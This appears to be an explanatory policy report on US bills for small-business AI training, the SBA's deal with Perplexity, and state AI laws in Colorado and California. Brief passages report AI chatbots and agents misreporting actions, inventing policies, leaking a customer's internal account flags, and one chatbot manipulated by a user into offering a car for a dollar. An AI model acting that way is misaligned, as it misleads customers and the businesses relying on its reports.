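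To help with accuracy, the SBA would consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a new advisory group. The group would have to include AI experts from business and academia, someone from an organization that works on reliable and private AI, and someone who knows how to write teaching materials. It would also include at least one person from each of the SBA's resource partners, such as the SBDCs and SCORE, someone from an SBA district office, and someone from a small-business association.

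The bill exempts this group from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires outside advisers to federal agencies to meet in public and keep open records. The exemption would let the group start faster, which helps with a 180-day deadline, but it would make it harder to see whether a member from an AI company had shaped the lessons. The SBA could also use material written by private companies.

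The main protection against such influence is a rule that the lessons may not favor any particular AI model, tool or developer. This should keep out open advertising, but it would be less effective against a subtler bias shared by all AI companies, which is to tell owners that they need AI.

The SBA has published AI guidance before without a law requiring it. Under President Biden, Administrator Isabel Casillas Guzman launched an online AI resource hub for small businesses in December 2024, according to the SBA (2024). She left office the next month. An administrator can drop or neglect a voluntary page, but the AI-WISE Act would require every future administrator to maintain the lessons.

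### How the bills match the obstacles

Compared with the obstacles that Crenshaw listed, the two bills are strongest on owners who don't know how AI applies to them.

| Reason for not using generative AI | AI for Main Street Act | AI-WISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure how it applies (about a third of non-users) | Guidance and training from a local adviser | Lessons on which tasks AI does reliably and whether a tool is worth adopting |
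| No trained workers (about one in five) | Training that a center could extend to a firm's staff | Free online lessons that staff could take |
| Regulatory uncertainty (about a third) | Help with using AI to comply with rules, but no specific duty to explain AI laws | Lessons on policies and terms for AI users, which could cover AI laws |

An adviser could help a restaurant owner by explaining which AI rules apply in her state. She would still not know what the legislature will do next year, and only legislators can remove that uncertainty.

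The bills could also succeed without raising the adoption rate. If a center helps ten owners evaluate AI and four sensibly decide against it, the training has worked for all ten. Neither bill requires anyone to collect the information that would show this, such as whether owners changed a decision after the training and how their businesses did afterward.

### A bill about the SBA's own AI

The third bill, the SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act (H.R. 8881), would require the SBA to explain how it uses AI itself, and would not provide any training. Brad Finstad, a Minnesota Republican, and George Latimer, a New York Democrat, wrote it. The SBA would have to report to the House and Senate small business committees within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, according to the text in the Congressional Record (2026). It would also have to brief the committees within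 30 days of each report.

The reports would cover the SBA's uses of AI and machine learning, their benefits and risks, and ways to manage both. The agency would have to explain how it can keep people involved in important decisions, tell which tasks AI does reliably, and decide whether a tool is worth adopting. The wording is nearly the same as in the AI-WISE Act, so the SBA would have to apply to its own work the lessons it would teach business owners. The answers matter to loan applicants if the SBA uses AI to flag suspected fraud.

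Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, told the House about a chatbot that New York City launched in 2023 to answer small firms' questions about regulations and city services. Journalists found that it consistently urged users to break the law, and the mayor later shut it down.

Finstad stressed that his bill neither requires the SBA to use AI nor forbids it. The SBA could list its tools in a report every year and change nothing. But the reports would give the committee something specific to ask about, and members have complained that the agency ignores their letters.

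### From the committee to the Senate

The committee approved both training bills 27 to 0 on November 18, 2025. The bills were similar, and the debate was friendly. Velázquez supported the AI for Main Street Act but warned that AI can backfire. She mentioned a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, where a user had manipulated the chatbot into offering a Tahoe for a dollar. The markup record included letters from OpenAI and Intuit, which both sell AI products.

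The House passed both bills on January 20, 2026, under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. The AI for Main Street Act passed 395 to 14, with 11 Republicans and 3 Democrats opposed, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 20, 2026* (2026). The AI-WISE Act passed by voice vote. The SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act went through a committee markup in May and passed the House on June 23, also under suspension and without a recorded vote.

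The bills passed easily partly because they put no duties on businesses and authorize no new spending, so neither party had much to oppose. Their easy passage is weaker evidence of how urgently members want them to become law.

The Senate received the two training bills on January 26 and referred them to its Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship, according to CongressDocket, a website that tracks legislation. The last confirmed status of all three House bills is from mid-July, when they were still pending in the Senate, according to Legis1.

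The AI for Main Street Act has the most visible support in the Senate. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced a Senate version, endorsed by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and by Salesforce, which sells AI software to businesses (Senator Todd Young, 2026). Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, announced his support in April (Senator Jon Husted, 2026). On August 5, Young was still describing what the bill would do if Congress passed it.

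This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. The 395 votes in January would not carry over, though they would make a second passage easier. The quickest route in December is for the Senate to pass the House's text by unanimous consent, because a Senate version would have to go back to the House. Any senator can block unanimous consent by objecting. Leaders can also attach small bills to one that has to pass, such as a spending bill.

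Cantwell has a second, more ambitious bill with Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican. It would have the Commerce Department work with the SBA to develop AI toolkits and distribute them to small businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Training for Small Business Offered in Bipartisan Senate Bill* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Moran Reintroduce Bill to Help Small Business Leverage AI Tools* adds that the department could create a grant program for organizations that teach from the materials, with at least 25 percent of the money going toward small businesses in rural or underserved communities.

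This bill (S. 3888) addresses two weaknesses of the House bills by providing a way to pay for training and requiring regular reports to Congress on its impact. But the department could fund the grants with private donations, and AI companies have an obvious reason to donate. A course that depends on their donations may not spend much time on reasons not to use a product.

### Free credits from Perplexity

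While the training bills were pending, the SBA began to promote one company's product. In June 2026 the AI company Perplexity announced the Main Street AI Accelerator, a $25 million program with the SBA. It offers $250 in credits each to up to 100,000 small businesses with loans from the SBA's two main programs, 7(a) and 504. Owners can spend the credits on Perplexity Computer, a system that connects to more than 400 business tools, including QuickBooks and Shopify, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SBA partners with Perplexity to launch $25M Main Street AI Accelerator* (2026).

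The $25 million is the face value of the credits, 100,000 times $250. Perplexity will spend less than that if some owners never claim their credits, or if the computing costs less than Perplexity charges for it. The SBA counts more than 34 million small businesses in the country, so even full take-up would reach only about 0.3 percent of them. Those firms have already persuaded a lender to back them, which suggests that they are better organized than average. They may well gain the most from the tool if the pattern in Kenya holds, but they are not the firms Cisneros was worried about.

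Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, said small firms often can't hire enough people to grow, and compared the product to getting "100 digital co-workers." He also said the company was investing in hands-on training for owners. That training could be valuable, since an owner who is still learning will soon use up $250 in credits. But Perplexity has a strong incentive to teach owners to use its own product, while an SBDC adviser is freer to suggest a cheaper one or the spreadsheet the owner already has.

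The SBA was already using Perplexity's software internally, and Shevelenko described the partnership as "very organic." The agency did not respond to Nextgov/FCW's requests for comment. Its chief information officer, Hartley Caldwell, called AI "the great equalizer" in GovCIO Media & Research's *SBA Sees AI as the 'Great Equalizer' for Small Businesses*, which also reported that the SBA was working with other technology partners on pilot programs. If several companies offer credits on similar terms, owners will be able to choose among them.

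Under the AI-WISE Act, the SBA's lessons could not favor Perplexity over its competitors. The rule covers only the lessons, so it would not apply to the Accelerator. An owner could take a neutral SBA course on choosing an AI tool and then receive an SBA-backed offer for a specific one. H.R. 8881 would at least require the SBA to report to Congress each year on its own use of AI, including Perplexity's products.

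### Whether the advice centers have room for AI

At the July 22 hearing with Paul Fitzpatrick, whose SBA office runs the SBDC program, the House Committee on Small Business said it wanted to examine how the office delivers counseling and training and how it is modernizing.

*Testimony of Associate Administrator Paul Fitzpatrick* (Fitzpatrick, 2026) did not show whether the centers could take on AI training. It mentioned neither AI nor the SBDCs by name, and gave no figures for advisers, clients or waiting times. Fitzpatrick described reviews to root out waste and fraud, a new system for managing grants, and a new grant program for training in manufacturing. He said resource partners were moving away from one-size-fits-all workshops and toward helping owners find capital and new markets. That shift makes sense for AI training too, but individual help takes more of an adviser's time than a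 workshop does.

Fitzpatrick said that in fiscal 2025 the SBA worked to distribute about $340 million in grants that the previous administration had delayed. Committee Democrats blame the current SBA for late payments to the same kinds of organizations. Both accounts could be partly true, since the Biden administration ran the agency for less than four months of that fiscal year and the Trump administration ran it for the rest. Who caused the delay matters little to a center waiting to pay its advisers. Fitzpatrick didn't say in his statement how much of the $340 million had reached the centers, or when.

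An unfunded duty to teach AI could take advisers' time away from other work. Suppose a center has four advisers who each spend 1,200 hours a year with clients, or 4,800 hours in all. If the center gives a tenth of that time to AI, it has 480 fewer hours for loan applications, business plans and everything else. At six hours per client, 80 owners would have to wait or go elsewhere. The loss would be smaller where the two kinds of help overlap, as when an adviser shows an owner how to draft a business plan with a chatbot. Advisers may also save time by using AI themselves.

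The administration's budget plans could matter much more than either bill. Legis1 reported in August that the administration had proposed cutting the SBA's budget from roughly $1 billion to $329 million and ending 15 of its 16 entrepreneurial development programs. Congress decides the budget and has kept funding the separate programs. If it approved the cuts and the SBDCs were the one program to survive, they would face new demand from owners who had relied on the others, just as the centers were supposed to start teaching AI. If the SBDCs were among the 15, the AI for Main Street Act would assign AI training to centers that had lost their federal funding.

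## Errors, bias and customer data

An owner who can't get help from an advice center has to judge an AI tool's risks alone. An imaginary shoe shop, for example, has 18 employees and no lawyer or technical staff. The owner pastes customers' orders and complaints into ChatGPT to draft replies. A chatbot on the shop's website answers questions about refunds, and screening software scores job applicants. These uses expose the shop to undisclosed resale of data, false statements and bias, the problems Cisneros raised at the hearing.

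### Customer records in a chatbot

When the owner pastes a complaint into ChatGPT, the customer's name, address and order history go to OpenAI, the company that runs it. The owner's plan determines what OpenAI may do with this data.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated eight weeks before the hearing, governs personal accounts. OpenAI generally keeps a conversation until the user deletes it and then removes it within 30 days, unless it has security or legal reasons to hold it longer. It may train its models on the conversation unless the user opts out. Deleting a chat doesn't remove text that OpenAI has already separated from the account for training. OpenAI also passes data to contractors such as hosting companies, to authorities when the law requires it, and to the new owner if another company buys OpenAI.

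In the same policy, OpenAI says it doesn't "sell" personal data. But the policy allows it to share limited data with marketing partners to advertise its own products elsewhere, a practice OpenAI first spelled out on April 30 (PPC Land, 2026). A spokesperson told Adweek that OpenAI shares identifiers such as cookie and device IDs, but not conversations, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI makes data-sharing official and prepares for EU ad expansion* (2026). ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, describes similar sharing in a newer version of the policy that took effect in September.

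These terms don't support the fear that OpenAI resells customer records. But the owner is still giving customers' details to a company those customers never chose to deal with, and OpenAI may by default use details entered in a personal account as training data.

A business subscription removes the second problem. OpenAI (2026) promises not to train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, which other companies use to build on its models, unless the customer agrees. But only customers on Enterprise and certain health and education plans can control how long OpenAI keeps their data. ChatGPT Business, the plan a shoe shop would probably buy, doesn't offer that control. Under their 2025 terms, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft could similarly train on consumer chats unless the user opted out, but not on business customers' data by default.

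The refund chatbot is a harder case because the shop probably bought it from a smaller software company that builds on one of these models. OpenAI's promises don't restrict what that company does with its own copy of the conversations, so the owner has to read the chatbot company's terms too. Legis1's summary of the hearing gives no example of such a company reselling data.

Even when nobody is selling customer data, a chatbot can leak it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent handled a refund request. The agent reasoned that it should not reveal the internal flags on the customer's account, then told her that her file contained concerns about her past refund behavior. The shoe shop can prevent this kind of leak by keeping such notes out of any system the chatbot can read.

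### Why chatbots state false things fluently

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. False sentences produced this way read as smoothly as true ones. If a shoe shop accepts returns for 14 days but most shops in the model's training data accept them for 30, the model is likely to answer "30 days" whenever it fails to use the shop's own rule.

Training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something, but much of it discourages this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 20 percent chance of being right expects 0.2 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it should always guess. If the test deducted half a point for a wrong answer,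 the expected score from guessing would be 0.2 − (0.8 × 0.5), or −0.2 points, and the model would do better to abstain. Kalai and his coauthors want the developers of the main benchmarks to deduct points for wrong answers in this way.

Better scoring would not remove every error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. But a model could fail on many obscure questions and still be highly reliable when a shop's customers ask about refunds.

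### How often AI gets customer service wrong

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI agents on 500 customer conversations from the live support service of T-Tech, a technology company, that the company's older bot had failed to handle. A second AI model checked each written answer for unsupported claims, distortions of the evidence and breaches of the company's rules. It flagged 17.5 percent of the answers from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model.

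GPT-5.5 could already search the company's rules. When the researchers gave it the full text instead, the rate fell only to 17.1 percent, so uploading the refund policy may not solve the problem for an owner. T-Tech got the rate much lower, to 8.6 percent, by training a smaller model on 4,270 past conversations.

Most of these errors were not serious. After T-Tech deployed the trained agent, professional reviewers found critical errors in 0.7 percent of the 722 conversation segments they checked. In a separate comparison, they found at least one error in 9.3 percent of its interactions, compared with 25.9 percent for the older, scripted bot. This is good evidence that AI can be more accurate than the software it replaces. But the shoe shop has neither thousands of transcripts for training nor professional reviewers, so it depends on its chatbot vendor to have them.

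Models do much worse when the task contains a trap. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 41 business tasks in a simulated company. In one refund task, a customer falsely claimed on the support ticket that a staff member had already agreed to a full refund. In other tasks, the system blocked an action and the model had to report this honestly. Of the runs that produced an answer, 40 percent contained a violation, most often a false claim about an action or a record. At the shoe shop, a model might tell a customer that her refund was on its way when no one had issued it.

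The researchers designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so 40 percent is not an everyday error rate. The differences between models are more informative, and they show that an owner can't safely choose a refund chatbot from a general ranking. Four models had overall rates of 22 to 24 percent, but on the refund and order tasks one of them, GPT-6 Astra, had no violations in 18 runs and another, Claude Opus 5.5, had 12.

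A small business owner also can't learn much from trying an AI tool once. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three older models on simulated retail and airline customer support. GPT-5 completed 79 percent of the retail tasks on average, but succeeded in all four attempts on only 58 percent of them. Across the models and settings, 27 to 78 percent of the runs the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as a made-up policy. An AI model judged the runs for violations, which adds some uncertainty to those figures.

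### Who pays when a chatbot misinforms a customer

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It suggested that he could apply for the discount after booking. Air Canada employees later told him that the airline didn't allow this.

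The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Business Law Today explains that the correct rule appeared elsewhere on the website, but the tribunal didn't expect customers to check one part of the site against another. It awarded the customer about C$650, plus interest and fees. GZERO Media quotes the tribunal's reasoning that it made no difference whether the information came from "a static page or a chatbot."

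The decision doesn't bind American courts, or even other Canadian ones, but US law has a similar idea. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a business can be bound by its agent's promise if the business led customers to believe that the agent could make it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this to chatbots, which carry the company's brand and do the work of its service staff. The test is what a reasonable customer would believe, and a customer who reads that the shoe shop takes returns for 30 days has no reason to doubt it.

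The same article describes a small British shop whose chatbot issued a code for 80 percent off. The owner canceled the order and refunded the customer's deposit. An 80 percent discount is much easier to recognize as a mistake than a 30-day return period, so the owner probably had a stronger legal position than Air Canada.

Publicity can settle a dispute before a court does. A Canadian car dealership's chatbot offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his BMW because it confused what he owed with what the dealership would pay. The dealership reinstated the offer after CBC News called, The Drive reported. The original misunderstanding started with a human employee, which shows how hard it can be to tell an AI error from a human one.

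The shoe shop can afford scattered mistakes. If its chatbot answers 2,000 refund questions a year and gets 0.7 percent of them seriously wrong, honoring all 14 mistakes at $90 a pair costs $1,260. A repeated mistake is more dangerous. If the chatbot gives everyone the wrong deadline and 200 customers return shoes late, the shop faces $18,000 in refunds, though it could resell some of the shoes.

The shop might try to recover that money from its chatbot vendor, but software contracts commonly disclaim accuracy and cap what the vendor owes. OpenAI's consumer policy warns users not to rely on its models' factual accuracy. The same warning wouldn't work well for the shop, because customers ask about refunds to get an answer they can rely on. A cheap precaution is to have the chatbot link to the written policy and pass any request for money to an employee. *PolicyGuard* (2026) proposes a more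 technical precaution, in which a second AI program blocks an action until the AI agent has taken the required steps, such as checking the customer's identity.

### How a screening tool can disadvantage a group

Screening software can discriminate without recording anyone's race, age or health, because other facts about applicants are correlated with them. Suppose the shoe shop's software rejects everyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history, and half of the rest. If 40 percent of applicants with a disability have such a gap, compared with 10 percent of the others, then the software accepts 30 percent of applicants with a disability and 45 percent of the others. Software that learns from past hiring decisions can pick up a rule like this without anyone writing it.

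In employment law, disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice screens out one group more than another and the employer can't show that the job requires the practice. Proving it doesn't require showing that anyone meant to discriminate.

A lending tool can do the same, for example by giving lower scores to applicants from ZIP codes where most residents are Black. The shoe shop would usually be the applicant here. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers business loans as well as personal ones, and a lender must comply even if it buys its scoring software from another company.

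### Whether the vendor or the employer answers for bias

The main test case in hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes, according to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026). In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

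His case depends on whether Workday counts as an agent under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, which covers an employer and "any agent" of the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, but let the disparate-impact claims continue. She reasoned that the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. A company would not be an agent if it merely sold a spreadsheet that an employer then used to filter out older workers.

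In May 2025 the judge let other applicants nationwide join the age claim against Workday. On June 22, 2026, three weeks before the hearing, she rejected most of Workday's objections to a new set of claims, including one that the software may use employment gaps as a proxy for disability (Fellows, 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

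A win for Mobley would add a defendant but would not release the employers from liability. Fellows, a lawyer who advises companies, expects employers to remain likely targets of lawsuits. The court has also ordered Workday to hand over its customer list, and SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* warns of follow-on claims against firms that use such tools.

An agent normally works under someone's control, which is a legal difficulty here because an employer can't see how Workday's software reaches its scores. Chang argues that a right to control is enough, even if the employer never uses it. An employer can override a score, change the settings or cancel the contract. Chang's reading of agency law is reasonable, but it weakens the shoe shop's position, because an owner who could have overridden the software will struggle to blame only the vendor.

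Putting a person in charge of the final decision doesn't necessarily help. Chang would treat a recommendation as a decision if recruiters almost never override it. If the owner interviews only the five applicants the software ranks highest, the software has in effect rejected everyone else.

### Whether existing law is enough

Supporters of "gap-filling" regulation can reply that contract, consumer-protection and civil-rights law already cover all of these problems. They are largely right about the misinformed shopper. If the chatbot promised her 30 days, contract and misrepresentation law gives her a claim, and a new AI law would add little.

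Revision Legal, a law firm, adds that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. Its example, a 2025 order against the company DoNotPay, is only partly relevant because DoNotPay had misled people about its own product, which it claimed could replace a human lawyer. The case may be more useful to the shoe shop as a buyer of AI, since a vendor that exaggerates what its chatbot can do risks breaking the same law.

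Civil-rights law leaves larger gaps. Title VII and the Americans with Disabilities Act apply to employers with at least 15 employees, and the federal age discrimination law applies to those with at least 20. The shoe shop has 18 employees, so only the first two laws apply to it. A 55-year-old rejected by its software would have no federal age claim against the shop, though many states' laws cover smaller employers.

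Enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Private lawsuits can continue because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so a small employer may be wrong to feel safe. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took down its guidance on how the law applies to AI hiring tools. Owners without lawyers lost a free explanation of their legal duties, which didn't change.

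Chang responds to worries about cost by saying that vendors and employers can divide the risk by contract, with one agreeing to cover the other's losses. That works for a large company whose lawyers can negotiate with Workday, but the shoe shop will probably have to accept a vendor's standard terms and could end up paying for losses from a bias it had no way to detect.

Existing law is weakest on data. If the refund chatbot's vendor promises not to sell conversations and sells them anyway, it has broken its contract and probably the FTC Act. If its terms permit the sale in a clause the owner never read, no general federal privacy law forbids it. The SECURE Data Act or a state law could fill that gap. The shop itself may be making a deceptive statement if its website promises customers that it never shares their data.

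## State AI laws or one federal standard

Either the states or Congress could fill the gaps in existing law. The Chamber and ACT want Congress to pass a national standard that overrides state rules. They argue that conflicting state laws hurt small firms most. That worry is reasonable for a small company that sells its own AI product in 30 states. A small firm that only uses AI has less reason to worry, because Colorado's and California's main rules on business use of AI cover important decisions about people, such as hiring, and little of what most shops do with a chatbot.

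### What the bill count and the surveys measure

ACT took its count of more than 1,100 state AI bills in 2025 from the Chamber. Most of those bills failed. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted that year, or roughly one for every 11 bills if the two counts used similar definitions. Many of these measures covered subjects such as deepfakes or state agencies' own use of AI and put no duties on a typical small business.

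ACT also told the committee that 65 percent of small businesses are concerned about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. The Chamber's survey question seems to have been broader. *Written Testimony of Ashli Watts* (Watts, 2026) describes it as covering different state laws on "privacy, AI, and technology" in states where a firm isn't headquartered. Watts, who runs the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, cited the figure in support of a federal privacy law. An owner who worries about California's privacy rules but not about AI laws could count toward the 65 percent. The share rose 14 points in a year, so concern is growing, but the figure doesn't show what any firm has spent.

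ACT also cites a survey in which a third of small firms said they would scale down their use of AI if faced with regulations like those in Colorado and California, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all. ACT doesn't say how the survey described those regulations, and few owners would know what they require without being told. The figures also come from a Chamber page published in November 2025, when Colorado had a stricter AI law that never took effect. They are therefore poor evidence of how owners will respond to the rules that start in January 2027.

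### What Colorado requires

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions, then postponed its start from February to June 2026. Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1, 2026. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

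The new law drops the most expensive duties in the old one, including mandatory risk-management programs and impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It also drops the exemption for companies with fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. Small firms lose little from that change, because the exemption mainly spared them the risk programs and impact assessments, which the new law doesn't require of anyone. A bigger loss is the legal protection for companies that follow a recognized AI risk framework, such as the federal one ACT recommends. The National Law Review notes that the new law removes this protection.

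Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about a person's access to jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care or essential government services. This means the AI's output has to be more than a trivial factor and has to affect the outcome. The law excludes advertising, product recommendations, routine customer service, and tools that only summarize or draft material for a person to review.

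A firm that uses AI in a covered decision has to:

- tell people beforehand, which it can do with a prominent notice or link;
- explain an unfavorable decision, and the AI's role in it, within 30 days;
- tell people on request how to obtain their data and correct errors in it;
- offer a human review on request, "to the extent commercially reasonable";
- keep records for three years.

The law also helps small firms. Software developers must tell business customers about a tool's known limitations and how to use it properly, which an owner would struggle to find out alone. In a discrimination case, the law divides fault between the developer and the business according to what each did. It generally voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. The shoe shop in the previous section, which had to accept its vendor's standard terms, would be better protected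 in Colorado.

Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must give the firm 60 days to fix it, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, which covers less than half of one employee's time, so enforcement against small firms will probably be rare.

### Colorado's unfinished rules

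Colorado's attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by January 1, the day the law takes effect. His office filed a first draft on August 11, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, and issued a revised one on October 6.

Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected to the revised draft's presumption that AI influenced a decision whenever the reviewer saw its output and reached the same result. An owner who read every application and agreed with the software would have to show that she had decided independently. Crenshaw also objected that firms would have to name each source of personal data, though the law's wording is "types, categories, and sources". If other companies held the data, a firm would have 15 days to list them all for the person asking.

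These are good objections from a small firm's point of view. An owner can post a notice without help but can't easily trace where her software vendor's data broker gets its data. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. Crenshaw replied that this statement doesn't bind later enforcement, and he asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, asked for stronger rules in the same comment period.

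*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended because Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over Colorado's 2024 law. Relying on that suspension would be risky for owners, because on November 20 *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the compliance deadline.

### What California requires

California has several sets of AI rules, and the business sizes they cover differ greatly. Its employment rules, in effect since October 1, 2025, make clear that an employer can break state discrimination law by using an automated system that harms applicants because of race, sex, disability or another protected trait, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). Employers must keep the system's data for four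 years. A puzzle game that reveals an applicant's disability may count as an illegal medical inquiry. The rules apply to employers with five or more employees, including part-time and seasonal workers, according to Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace*.

A second set of rules, under the state's privacy law, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Businesses must give notice before using AI to make a significant decision without human involvement, and in many cases must offer a way to opt out or appeal to a person. According to Zweifel-Keegan, these rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half of their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Most small firms meet none of these criteria.

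The legislature also passed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). An employer that relied mainly on such a system would need a person to corroborate the result and would have to notify the worker. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a group of laws on AI and workers on September 30 (ABC News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026), and SB 947 was probably among them. If so, its requirements take effect on July 1, 2027 (CDF Labor Law, 2026).

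### A landscaping company with 20 employees

Suppose a landscaping company has 20 employees and $4 million in annual revenue. It uses a chatbot to write advertisements and draft quotes, which triggers none of these rules. It also uses software to rank job applicants. In one year, 60 people apply for four jobs and the owner interviews the 12 whom the software ranks highest, so the software influences who gets hired.

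| | If the company is in Colorado | If the company is in California |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that apply to its hiring software | Senate Bill 26-189, which has no size exemption | Employment rules, but not the privacy rules |
| Telling applicants about the AI | Required | Not required |
| Explaining a rejection | Required within 30 days | Not required |
| Human review on request | Required if commercially reasonable | Not required |
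| Keeping records | Three years | Four years |

In Colorado, the owner might spend eight hours reading the vendor's documents and writing a notice and a standard rejection letter. Sending the letter to the 56 unsuccessful applicants and filing the records takes two more hours. If three of them ask for a review and each review takes an hour and a half, the total is 14.5 hours, or $725 at $50 an hour. A lawyer who checks the paperwork for five hours at $400 an hour adds $2,000. The first year costs $2,725, and later years cost about $325.

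These costs are guesses. They are far below the $20,000 a year used earlier to illustrate fixed costs, but they may still be too much for this company. If the software saves 20 minutes on each of 60 applications, it saves 20 hours a year, worth $1,000 before the subscription fee. The owner would not recover the first year's costs until the fourth year, so she might sensibly go back to reading the applications herself.

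The lawyer's fee makes up most of the first-year cost. If the attorney general or an advice center published a model notice and letter that owners could trust, the first year would cost $725, which is less than the software saves. For a company this small, a free template could matter more than preemption.

Operating in both states would add little extra work, because the company could send the Colorado notice to everyone and keep all its records for four years. Differing state rules are expensive when they conflict or when a firm needs a lawyer to compare them, but a firm can often meet two sets of rules by following the stricter one.

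### The SECURE Data Act

John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, sponsors the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), the privacy bill Crenshaw endorsed at the hearing. The bill would let people see, correct, delete and download the personal data companies hold about them. They could opt out of targeted advertising, data sales and some automated profiling. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data, such as a person's race or precise location. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the law, and individuals could not sue under it.

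The bill would spare many small firms these duties. Watts testified that it follows Kentucky's approach, which covers companies that process data on more than 100,000 Kentuckians or earn significant revenue from selling data. She said a food truck, for example, would not need a compliance team. The landscaping company would almost certainly be exempt too.

The dispute over the bill is mostly about its wording. It would preempt state laws "related to" its provisions, a phrase the Supreme Court has read in other laws as reaching any state law with a connection to the federal subject. In a June 3 letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) contrasted that wording with an earlier bill's, which would have preempted only what the bill "covered". The Court held in 1993 that "covering" is the narrower term, and that it displaces a state law only if federal rules substantially subsume the same subject.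 Under the earlier bill's wording, Congress would have to match each state duty it wanted to remove.

It is unclear how much state AI law the clause would override. California's rules on automated decisions would be the easiest to override because they are part of its privacy law. Colorado's rights to correct data would also be at risk, since the federal bill has its own right of correction. Colorado's duty to explain a rejection would be harder to override, and discrimination law harder still. The bill is meant to give small firms certainty, but it could at first reduce it because courts would probably need years to settle these questions.

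The bill's last confirmed step was a House subcommittee hearing on June 3. At the end of June, Durbin (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Marty Durbin Written Testimony*, was still urging the Energy and Commerce Committee to advance it. Like the training bills, it lapses on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

### Where the $200 billion comes from

Supporters of the bill often say that a patchwork of state privacy laws could cost small businesses $200 billion. The figure comes from *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, a January 2022 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives funding from technology companies. Watts made clear that the figure covers ten years. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce left out the period in its June letter, so a reader could mistake the figure for an annual cost.

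ITIF's central assumption was that all 50 states would pass their own privacy laws. It estimated that companies would spend about $100 billion a year complying with the laws of states other than their own, including $20 billion to $23 billion by small firms. The lower figure averages about $550 a year for each of the country's 36 million small businesses, though most would pay nothing and some would pay far more.

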